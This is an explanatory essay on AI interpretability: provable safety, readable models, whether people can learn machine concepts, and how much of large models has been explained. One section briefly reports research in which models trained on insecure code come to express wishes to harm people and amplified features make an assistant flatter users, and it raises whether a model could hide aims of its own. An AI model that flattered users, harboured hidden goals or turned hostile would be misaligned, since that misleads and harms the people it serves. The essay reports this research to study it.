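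The main objection is that the real world is hard to describe in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge how hard it would be to specify that a chatbot must never give "harmful" advice. The same suggestion might help one person and injure another, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. The researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

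Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the demand for proof. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, they give the example of the "rowhammer" attack on computer memory. Someone might prove that a program can't change a certain memory cell, using a circuit diagram that assumes ideal transistors. But in a real computer, the program can change that cell without writing to it, by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side and so disturbing it electrically.

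Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps gives a guarantee of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand, a guarantee over 1,000 steps is only about 37%. To reach 99%, ε would have to be about one in 100,000. The formula shows how weak a guarantee is, but someone still has to estimate ε, and estimates tend to leave out surprises like rowhammer.

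They also argue that any AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the AI's own model of the world could be as hard to read as the rest of the AI. According to the paper, a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both readable and highly accurate. The paper suggests verifying safety against a range of things people might do, instead of predicting which they will do. This is safer but can be very restrictive. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever a pedestrian did might never be able to drive past one.

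### Models simple enough to read

Rudin's proposal in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) avoids many of these difficulties because it concerns narrower decisions. Rudin shares Durán and Jongsma's doubts about using a second model to explain an opaque one, since the two models may give the same output for different reasons.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS. Their model used race, so they concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin says COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. The company keeps the formula secret, so outsiders can't read it to find out.

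COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but Rudin reports that a model with three short rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well. The longer form is also more prone to error. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

She became interested in readable models while working on New York City's power grid, where some records dated from the 19th century. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she told Scallan (2026) that her first, opaque model was "a disaster" that recommended senseless repairs. When she switched to simple models, the power company's engineers could see what was wrong and help correct both the models and the data. The simple models were ultimately more accurate than the opaque ones.

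Rudin explains results like these with what statisticians call the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If L(f) is the error of a model f, and f* is the best model available, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

When this set is large, it probably includes some simple models. Noise in the data makes it harder to tell good models apart. If a simple model is right 65% of the time in a test on 1,000 people, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a complex model that scores 66% may be no better. Rudin and her collaborators have proved that, under quite general conditions, noise lets simple models perform as well as complex ones.

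This is a good answer to London's worry that preferring simple models would lead to deaths, because choosing a readable model doesn't harm patients if it is just as accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that opaque models are ever necessary for high-stakes decisions and says most people don't try to build a readable alternative. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who thinks legislators could require readable models wherever they perform equally well. He sees the obstacle as commercial, since nobody will pay for a few rules they can apply in their head.

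Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of data in which each column means something, such as a person's age, whereas a single pixel in a photograph means almost nothing. She accepts that deep neural networks have large advantages in computer vision, and claims only that researchers can build some forms of interpretability into them without losing accuracy. Her 2021 survey with colleagues, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, lists as unsolved challenges untangling neural networks and making reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) interpretable.

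Language models are even further from Rudin's best cases. They learn from enough text to support very complicated models, and larger models have kept predicting that text better. Nobody has produced a model that converses like a modern chatbot and that a person can read in full. Rudin's rule would therefore keep language models out of many high-stakes decisions for now, but it doesn't provide a readable replacement.

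### How much is enough, and who would wait

Critics of the precondition view often reply that nobody has said how much understanding would count as "full". Yudkowsky and Soares's guess about interpretability spans a factor of 100, and they don't define the point at which the field would be ready. Barez and colleagues list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems. Without a threshold, developers can't know whether they have met the condition, and a critic can always find something they haven't explained.

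This is less of a problem for Rudin, who can compare the accuracy of two models, or for Tegmark and Omohundro, since a proof either passes the checker or doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they accept justified risks and aren't asking for every last bit of risk to be removed. They compare AI to a car "careening toward a cliff", whose driver should stop without first working out the exact safe distance. This analogy works only for someone who already believes the cliff is there, so it can't replace the argument that disaster is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares also roughly describe a mature field, whose experts would know which parts of an AI to monitor, what the signals meant and how the AI would change as it became more capable.

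The other common reply is that waiting has downsides, especially if rivals don't wait. Amodei wants people to understand powerful AI before it transforms their lives, but he also wants democracies to build it before autocracies do. He suggests that restricting chip exports could give democracies a lead, and that democracies could use part of that lead to make interpretability more reliable.

Whether racing makes sense depends on how much safer the more careful developer would be. If a careful company had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless one had a 50% chance, there would be a case for the careful company trying to win. If both had a 95% chance, winning would be almost worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares think every developer is close to the second case, so they want all countries to stop, not just one company.

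Such a halt would need preparation. According to the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* calls for countries to begin tracking AI hardware soon, because a later halt will be difficult without the necessary technology, even if governments want one. Tracking chips doesn't require anyone to understand a neural network, so governments could start before researchers agree on how much understanding is enough. There is some support for a coordinated slowdown. Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns, and in 2026, according to Clark, about 1,337 employees signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress.

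## Do AI systems use concepts that people cannot learn?

If an AI system used concepts that no person could learn, anyone who insisted on fully understanding it before using it would wait forever. Machines have already produced ideas that were new to people. Whether that is a problem depends on why people hadn't thought of them.

Sometimes people only lack a word for a concept. Russian speakers have to choose between separate words for light blue and dark blue, as Pierucci and colleagues mention, while English speakers can call both "blue". An English speaker can learn the two Russian words in a minute. Other concepts take years of study, such as the idea that some infinities are larger than others, which mathematicians developed only in the 19th century. There may be concepts that no human could grasp after any amount of teaching, just as no dog will understand prime numbers. Only concepts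 of this last kind would make it impossible in principle to fully understand AI systems.

### Philosophers on the limits of human concepts

In his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Thomas Nagel argued that people can't know what it is like to navigate by echolocation, however much they learn about bats' brains. He also thought there could be facts that humans would never comprehend, even if the species lasted forever, because their minds can't form the necessary concepts. These differ from facts that people just haven't discovered. Nagel illustrated the second kind with the larger infinities, which would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Cantor discovered them.

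Nagel's bat example is an imperfect comparison for neural networks, though, because Nagel thought people couldn't know the bat's experience. People know what a bat can tell apart by echolocation, and they build sonar on the same principle. To explain a network, researchers need to know what it can tell apart, and they can study that without deciding whether the network experiences anything.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, so it would be surprising if people had no limits. McGinn believed that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. His comparison with other animals makes human limits plausible but doesn't show where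 they are, and a network trained on human writing might never learn concepts beyond them.

Donald Davidson, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), argued that the idea of a way of thinking that nobody could translate into ours makes no sense. We can work out what a stranger means and believes, he reasoned, only by assuming that we agree about a great deal. If we could translate nothing, we would have no reason to think the stranger's noises were a language. Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, and a philosopher among them who reasoned like Davidson would wrongly conclude that no such theory could exist.

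Davidson's argument does not fully settle the question about AI. Language models converse in English, so nobody thinks they are wholly untranslatable, but they may use a few distinctions that people can't translate. Davidson doubted that even partial failures of translation make sense, because he saw no clear line between having a different concept and having a different opinion. But researchers can test whether a network uses a pattern of activations by changing the pattern and observing the effect, even if nobody can translate it. Davidson's interpreter couldn't do that with a stranger.

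### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues more directly that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. He draws on a result from computer science that any general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that another computer can run. Deutsch thinks the brain is universal in this sense, and that the ability to create explanations is universal too. An AI might think faster and remember more, but people can compensate by using paper and computers.

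The result about computers doesn't establish Deutsch's claim about explanation. The philosopher John Searle described a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the questions or the answers. Similarly, a person could carry out every step of a network's calculation and learn nothing about what the network was doing. Deutsch gets some separate support for his claim from the history of science, in which people have repeatedly explained things that once seemed beyond them.

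Human limits on time and memory are a separate problem. A model that used all of its trillion parameters would need about two trillion additions and multiplications to produce one word or word fragment. A person doing one per second without sleeping would need about 63,000 years. Deutsch can reasonably answer that nobody has to do this. Computers can do the arithmetic, and an explanation can leave out such detail, just as astronomers explain a planet's orbit without tracking its atoms.

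But a computer can't shorten an explanation that is long because its subject is complicated. If the shortest adequate explanation of a concept took 1,000 years to study, no one could learn the concept, even with the explanation written down. People could divide the work, as about 100 mathematicians did to classify mathematical objects called finite simple groups. But their proof fills thousands of pages in hundreds of articles, and hardly anyone has mastered all of it. So even if Deutsch is right that no concept is too strange for people to understand, some might take too long to learn. This is the argument from size again, and it is a much bigger problem for explaining a whole model than for explaining any one concept in it.

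### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best experiment on whether people can learn a machine's concepts uses chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that the values of many human chess concepts can be worked out from the program's activations. If networks used human concepts only because they were trained on human text, AlphaZero should use very few, so this result is evidence against the argument from origin. The game itself seems to have led people and the program to some of the same concepts.

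Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that players didn't have. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one that it had considered, and searched for a direction v in its activations that satisfied:

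v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the worse one. The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. If it stays higher throughout the preferred continuation than in the worse one, v may represent part of the reason AlphaZero preferred it. Many directions satisfy the condition, so the researchers chose one that involved few neurons.

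They then used two tests to discard more than 98% of the candidates. The first used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. They kept a concept only if the student disagreed with the final version about the best move in more than 80% of the concept's positions, and got better at new positions after training on examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second test kept only candidates that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's own games than from games between human grandmasters, and it removed 27.1% of the rest.

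Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. They were never told what the surviving concepts were. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
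| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score improved from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it further, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so the detour isn't the waste of time it seems. In AlphaZero's plan, White gives up its queen a few moves later for less valuable pieces. That trade leaves White better off only if the pawn has advanced; otherwise White is losing.

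People can follow this plan once they see it, and each of its elements was already known. Schut and colleagues admit that its connection to the other puzzles for the same concept isn't obvious, and their description of that connection is vague. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two of four new ones.

The researchers call this small study a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. Studying AlphaZero's games may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. The researchers checked for such an effect in the AI student, which learned less from randomly chosen positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026),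 a summary of a book excerpt, adds that it is hard to judge how completely the players understood the ideas, and that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles.

Schut and colleagues wanted concepts they could teach, so they kept only those that another AI could learn from examples. Many of the rejected candidates were probably noise, or useful in only one position. But if any were real concepts that no human could learn, this procedure might well have discarded them. The study provides some evidence that people can learn new concepts from a machine, but no evidence that they can learn all of them.

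### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody had words for what AlphaZero was doing. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent such words. They expect even familiar labels to mislead, because researchers who find a neuron that tracks something like sentiment and call it the "sentiment neuron" will tend to assume that the model's concept of sentiment matches their own. Using a new word would remind researchers to check whether it does.

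The researchers add one new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. To capture a model's own standard for a good answer, they had Google's Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote one in rich, enthusiastic language. Gemma had often given its lowest scores to refusals, and when they asked for a recipe that was extremely "not good", it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients.

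The effect was modest. On Gemma's own five-point scale, the "good" answers averaged 3.8 and the "not good" ones 3.2. The paper's two other experiments instead taught the model human ideas about length and variety.

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word to make Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the suggestion had seemed like a mistake. The same request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, cut the median from 37 sentences to four. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms".

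Two models treat the word "lack" as a request to be brief. People don't share this association, but anyone can learn it from that one sentence. The researchers also asked Gemma to describe its new words at length, then used the descriptions in place of the words. Averaged over seven concepts, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour and the descriptions 83%. Ordinary English therefore captured most of what these words did, though this is less surprising because the researchers had started from human concepts such as flattery and brevity.

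The case for new words doesn't depend on any concept being unlearnable. The original paper accepts that it may be possible to describe any concept at length in existing words, but argues that long descriptions are too clumsy to think with. Architecture would be hard to discuss if people had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house".

### Image patterns that look like nothing

Some image classifiers use patterns that seem much stranger. A change that most people wouldn't notice can make a network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat. Many researchers regarded this as a malfunction until Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* in 2019.

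"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) describes an experiment on a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The researchers altered each photograph slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the new collection looked full of errors, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". Yet a second network trained only on this collection classified 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, when guessing would get 10%. It could only have learned this from the tiny changes. The patterns that led the first network to classify a dog as a cat must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs of cats and help to identify them, even though they look meaningless to people.

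Later work made these patterns seem less like a nonhuman understanding of cats. In the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool a network but teach a second network nothing useful, so some alterations are just malfunctions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li and colleagues found that the patterns are much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images, so they may be shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

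People may also be somewhat sensitive to the small image changes that mislead AI systems. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered to make AI systems more likely to label it "cat" more often than chance, even when the picture showed something else.

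These patterns are probably the clearest examples of something that networks use and people ordinarily don't. People may still be able to understand patterns they can't see, just as they understand infrared light well and build cameras that detect it. Researchers can already measure these image patterns, create them and predict their effects. They still have no short description of what the patterns consist of, but nobody has shown that one is impossible.

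### Are networks converging on the same representations?

If there were one best way to represent the world, sufficiently capable networks might all arrive at it, and perhaps people would be close to it too. Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They argue that few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, so networks that can do more tasks have fewer representations available to them.

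To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the first a set of pictures and the second the captions. For each item i, they found the k items that each model treated as most similar to it, and measured how many were on both lists:

overlap = average over all i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

A(i) and B(i) are the two models' lists of neighbours for picture i. If each list for a picture of a volcano has ten neighbours and the lists share three, the overlap is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with vision models. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones also had more overlap with one another.

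Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models can seem more alike because of how similarity is measured. Some measures of similarity rise when models represent each item with more numbers, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, there are 768 chances to get a high score by luck.

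To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They took a score τ that these meaningless pairings exceeded only about 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

If τ is 0.2, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.5. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap between neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how close they are or on the overall arrangement.

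Other researchers have since disputed how much agreement remains after the correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) joins all the items into one network using the shortest possible links. It finds that more capable models agree more on these links too, and takes this as evidence of large-scale agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeats the earlier one. It also argues that correcting the best match across layers can remove a real trend as well as a false one, and it treats convergence on an overall arrangement as an open question.

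*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that even the local agreement between vision and language models dropped when it was measured on larger collections of pictures and captions. The models agreed well about broad categories but less about fine differences within them. According to Shi and colleagues, part of the drop is an effect of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) argues that the models look less similar than they are because a single caption leaves out much of what is in a picture.

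### Agreement between models and agreement with people

Even perfect convergence would not show that people could understand the shared concepts because, as Pierucci and colleagues note, two systems could arrive at the same distinction and people might still have no way to describe it. For example, the word "lack" meant brevity to both Gemma and Gemini but not to their users. The tiny image patterns are a better example. Changes designed to fool one network often fool others that learned separately, so those networks have something in common that people don't share.

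Two models can also treat the same items as similar because of different features. One might group pictures of penguins by the animal and another by the snow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection, that measures of similarity can't determine what a representation is about.

Comparing models with people is more informative. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks' judgements of visual similarity matched human ones, though nobody had trained the networks to imitate people. This makes a large overlap with human concepts more likely. But the comparisons between vision and language models are biased towards finding such an overlap, because they depend on human-written captions. If a vision model tracked something that nobody would mention in a caption, these comparisons couldn't show whether another model tracked it too.

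### Psychological descriptions of AI assistants

Ordinary human concepts describe how AI assistants behave surprisingly well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict what someone will write next, a language model needs some representation of that person's beliefs, aims and style, so it learns to simulate a huge range of characters during its first stage of training. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant, whose behavior people can explain much as they would explain that of a character in a novel.

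When researchers train a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it may start writing that it wants to harm people. This doesn't happen when they use the same code but change the requests to ask for insecure code. The difference makes sense if training changes how the model represents the Assistant's character. A programmer who secretly adds security holes is probably malicious, but one who adds them on request may just be following instructions.

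Some evidence also comes from inside the models. For example, certain features are active when people in the training text flatter someone. When researchers amplify those features, the Assistant flatters its users. So the model seems to use the same representations for the Assistant as for people.

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete this account is. The underlying model might have aims of its own and only be playing the Assistant, or it might be more like a neutral simulator. Their theory is also mainly about the Assistant character. A reader can predict what Hamlet will do without knowing anything about Shakespeare's brain, and people might predict an assistant's behaviour well without having concepts for much of the computation that produces it. A few unfamiliar features inside a model also wouldn't necessarily prevent people from predicting what it will do.

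### The sampling problem

Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside language models, but this is weak evidence when the methods start from such concepts, as Pierucci and colleagues argue. Researchers train a probe, a simple program that reads some property from a model's activations, on examples that people have already labelled. Another method compares neurons with a fixed list of visual concepts, and a third starts with a written description of a personality trait.

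If researchers test a model for 500 human concepts and find 480, they have shown that it has 96% of the concepts on their list. They still don't know what share of the model's concepts are human, because it might have 20 others or 20,000.

It is better to start from the network's own parts and try to explain whatever turns up. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B did this for neurons and left only a small share not yet understood. This is some of the best evidence that strange concepts are rare, at least in individual neurons, but more exact labels would make it stronger. The descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested left out a fair amount of what neurons do, perhaps because the wording was careless or because people have no concept for what was missing. Neither study can rule out unfamiliar concepts spread across many neurons.

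### What would settle the question

Pierucci and colleagues would look for a stable, influential pattern that nobody can label. The most convincing evidence of an unlearnable concept would be such a pattern that people also could not be taught to recognize. To test this, experts would study examples with feedback for months, then predict where the pattern would appear in new cases. If they did no better than chance, while an AI learned the pattern from the same examples, the difficulty would probably lie with people and not with the examples. No one has found a case like this. Even such a case would not quite prove that the concept was unlearnable, since people might succeed with better teaching or another ten years of practice.

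Evidence that people can learn a model's concepts would be easier to get. Researchers could choose features at random, without first discarding those that seemed hard to teach, and give a comparison group unrelated examples to study. If people learned all of 300 randomly chosen features, researchers could use the 3/n rule to conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the model's features were unlearnable. In a model with 30 million features, up to 300,000 could still be unlearnable. Researchers would also have to test more than recognition. The grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but full understanding requires an account that others can follow. A good final test would be whether people who had learned a concept could explain it to someone who hadn't seen the examples.

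## How much of a large model has been explained so far?

Researchers have measured the share of prompts they can explain, the share of a model's activations they can rebuild, and the share they can put into words. None of these measures how much of the whole model has been explained, and a high score on one can accompany a low score on another.

### A quarter of the prompts

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which includes attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The graph for the prompt 36 + 59 showed two routes to the answer. On one route, features for numbers roughly the size of 36 and 59 activated a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that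 is closest to 92 is 95, so the two routes together give the right answer.

The feature for endings in 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as a list of references where the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number. So the researchers had probably found a general-purpose part of the model rather than one specific to a single prompt.

Anthropic researchers estimated that their graphs of a model's computation gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had chosen the prompts themselves, and most were short, so the figure might well be lower for a random sample of what users type. Even a successful graph left out much of the computation. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic said understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work.

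The estimate describes the method as it was in early 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools that let other researchers draw graphs for open models. In July, its researchers began to trace why attention heads pick out particular earlier words, which the original graphs did not explain.

### What sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations from a list of features, but never exactly. To measure how much the error matters, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how much worse it predicts text.

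The usual way of reporting the result makes the loss in performance look small. Deleting the activations at one layer might raise a model's prediction error from 2.0 to 10, for example, while replacing them with the autoencoder's version raises it only to 2.2. The autoencoder has then "recovered" (10 − 2.2)/(10 − 2), or 97.5%, of the performance that deletion would destroy. But a model with a whole layer deleted is nearly useless, so even a poor reconstruction can score well.

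Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggested asking how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model that performed as badly as the damaged one. Small improvements in error become very expensive as models get better. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that, when developers spend their computing power C efficiently, the error L follows roughly this rule:

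L − E ∝ C^(−0.154)

E is the error that no model could avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They put it at about 1.69 for their data. If the error rises from L to L̂, the damaged model is equivalent to one trained with this fraction of the original computing power:

((L − E) / (L̂ − E))^6.5

For the imaginary model, that is (0.31/0.51)^6.5, or about 1/25. So the same autoencoder keeps 97.5% of the performance on one measure and about 4% on the other.

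Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model perform as if it had been trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of its computing power. OpenAI reported in June 2024 that an autoencoder with 16 million features reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Both figures are for a single layer. Neel Nanda replied to Bushnaq that such conversions are uncertain because the right curve relating performance to computing power is hard to find for a given model. He also said he didn't think anyone knew how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality.

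Some of what sparse autoencoders miss follows a pattern. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict about half of an autoencoder's error from the original activations. They also found that larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. If the missing part consisted only of rare features that a larger autoencoder would capture, one would expect larger autoencoders to do well on more of those passages.

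These figures are from 2024 and apply to one method. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are already readable, researchers could avoid this loss by studying the neurons directly, since a model's own neurons reproduce its activations exactly. They would still have to show that their descriptions of those neurons were complete.

### A practical test that autoencoders failed

Google DeepMind's *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025) shows how the missing information can matter in practice. The researchers tried to detect harmful requests from users, and compared detectors built from an autoencoder's features with an ordinary probe trained on the raw activations.

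The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt that weren't in its training data. A detector that used the single best feature couldn't fit even the training examples well. A detector that used about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of prompt but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The researchers then gave the ordinary probe the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones, and it also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoder seemed to have discarded some information about harmful intent, the kind a safety team would most want to keep.

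The test was hard for autoencoders because the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. But if the features were a complete inventory of the model, we would expect them to include harmful intent.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Thomas Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol reported a different problem in January 2025. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose parameters were still random, then had an AI model label the features and tested how well each label predicted when its feature would be active. In many cases, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models.

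A random network scrambles its input, but different words still produce different activations, so an autoencoder can find a pattern that is active whenever the word "volcano" appears. The label "volcano" will be accurate, but the pattern comes from a regularity in the text that the network has merely preserved. Heap and colleagues concluded that a good score doesn't guarantee that researchers have found features the network learned or uses. They recommended routine comparisons with random networks and measures of how abstract a feature is. A feature for hedging, for example, is much harder to attribute to regularities in the text than a feature for a single word.

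According to Méloux and colleagues, even causal analyses, which intervene on a feature and observe what changes, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives. They point out that neuroscientists had to learn a similar lesson after different research groups analysed the same data to answer the same question and got different results.

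Some feature labels still seem to be meaningful. Suppressing the activations associated with dates and Bible verses stopped a model from saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, and it would be surprising if meaningless labels had led to that fix. But the number of features with good labels, which can run into the millions, is a poor measure of how much of a model has been explained.

### Two ways to add on a clock

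The network that Nanda and colleagues explained adds modulo 113 by turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks on modular addition and found that some used a different method, named "Pizza".

The pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five o'clock is at 150. The point halfway along a straight line between them lies in the direction of 210 degrees, or seven o'clock. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, or two o'clock. In general, with w as before, the midpoint is:

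½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The second bracket gives the midpoint's direction, which depends only on a + b. The factor in front of it gives the midpoint's distance from the centre of the dial, which depends on how far apart a and b are. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction, so this dial gives no answer. With an odd modulus such as 113, two numbers are never exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and the network has to use other dials for those.

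Researchers can tell the clock and pizza methods apart by measuring a network's confidence, which should be the same for every pair with the clock method but vary between pairs with the pizza method. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or random starting parameters could determine which method it learned. Some networks used both at once, and others did something more complicated.

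An explanation of one network may therefore not apply to every other network that does the same job. This doesn't prevent researchers from fully explaining a particular network, as long as they check which method it uses. The difference between methods may also matter less than it seems. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the clock and the pizza are both versions of one more abstract method, in which each dial narrows down the answer and the network combines the results. If so, whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

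### Several explanations that pass the same tests

A more serious problem arises when several explanations fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (February 2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions. The networks were so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation and check each one against the field's usual tests.

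One network that researchers studied computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. They found dozens of circuits inside the network that each reproduced its answers perfectly, and each circuit could typically be interpreted in hundreds of ways. When they instead started from a possible algorithm and looked for it in the network, several different algorithms passed their tests.

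One neuron can support two readings, depending on which activations count as "on". For example, a neuron's activation might be the number of true statements out of two, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts any value of at least 1 as "on" will say that the neuron detects whether at least one statement is true, while one who counts only 2 will say that it detects whether both are. Each description correctly predicts when the neuron is on, by that researcher's definition.

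A related problem in larger models is that autoencoders can find different features in the same model. In January 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, with the same data but different random starting points. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, they shared only 30% of them. The number of features also depends on the autoencoder's size, because a larger one may split a feature for punctuation into separate features for commas and full stops. So a claim to have explained, say, 60% of a model's features is hard to interpret unless the list of features reflects more than the autoencoder's size and starting point.

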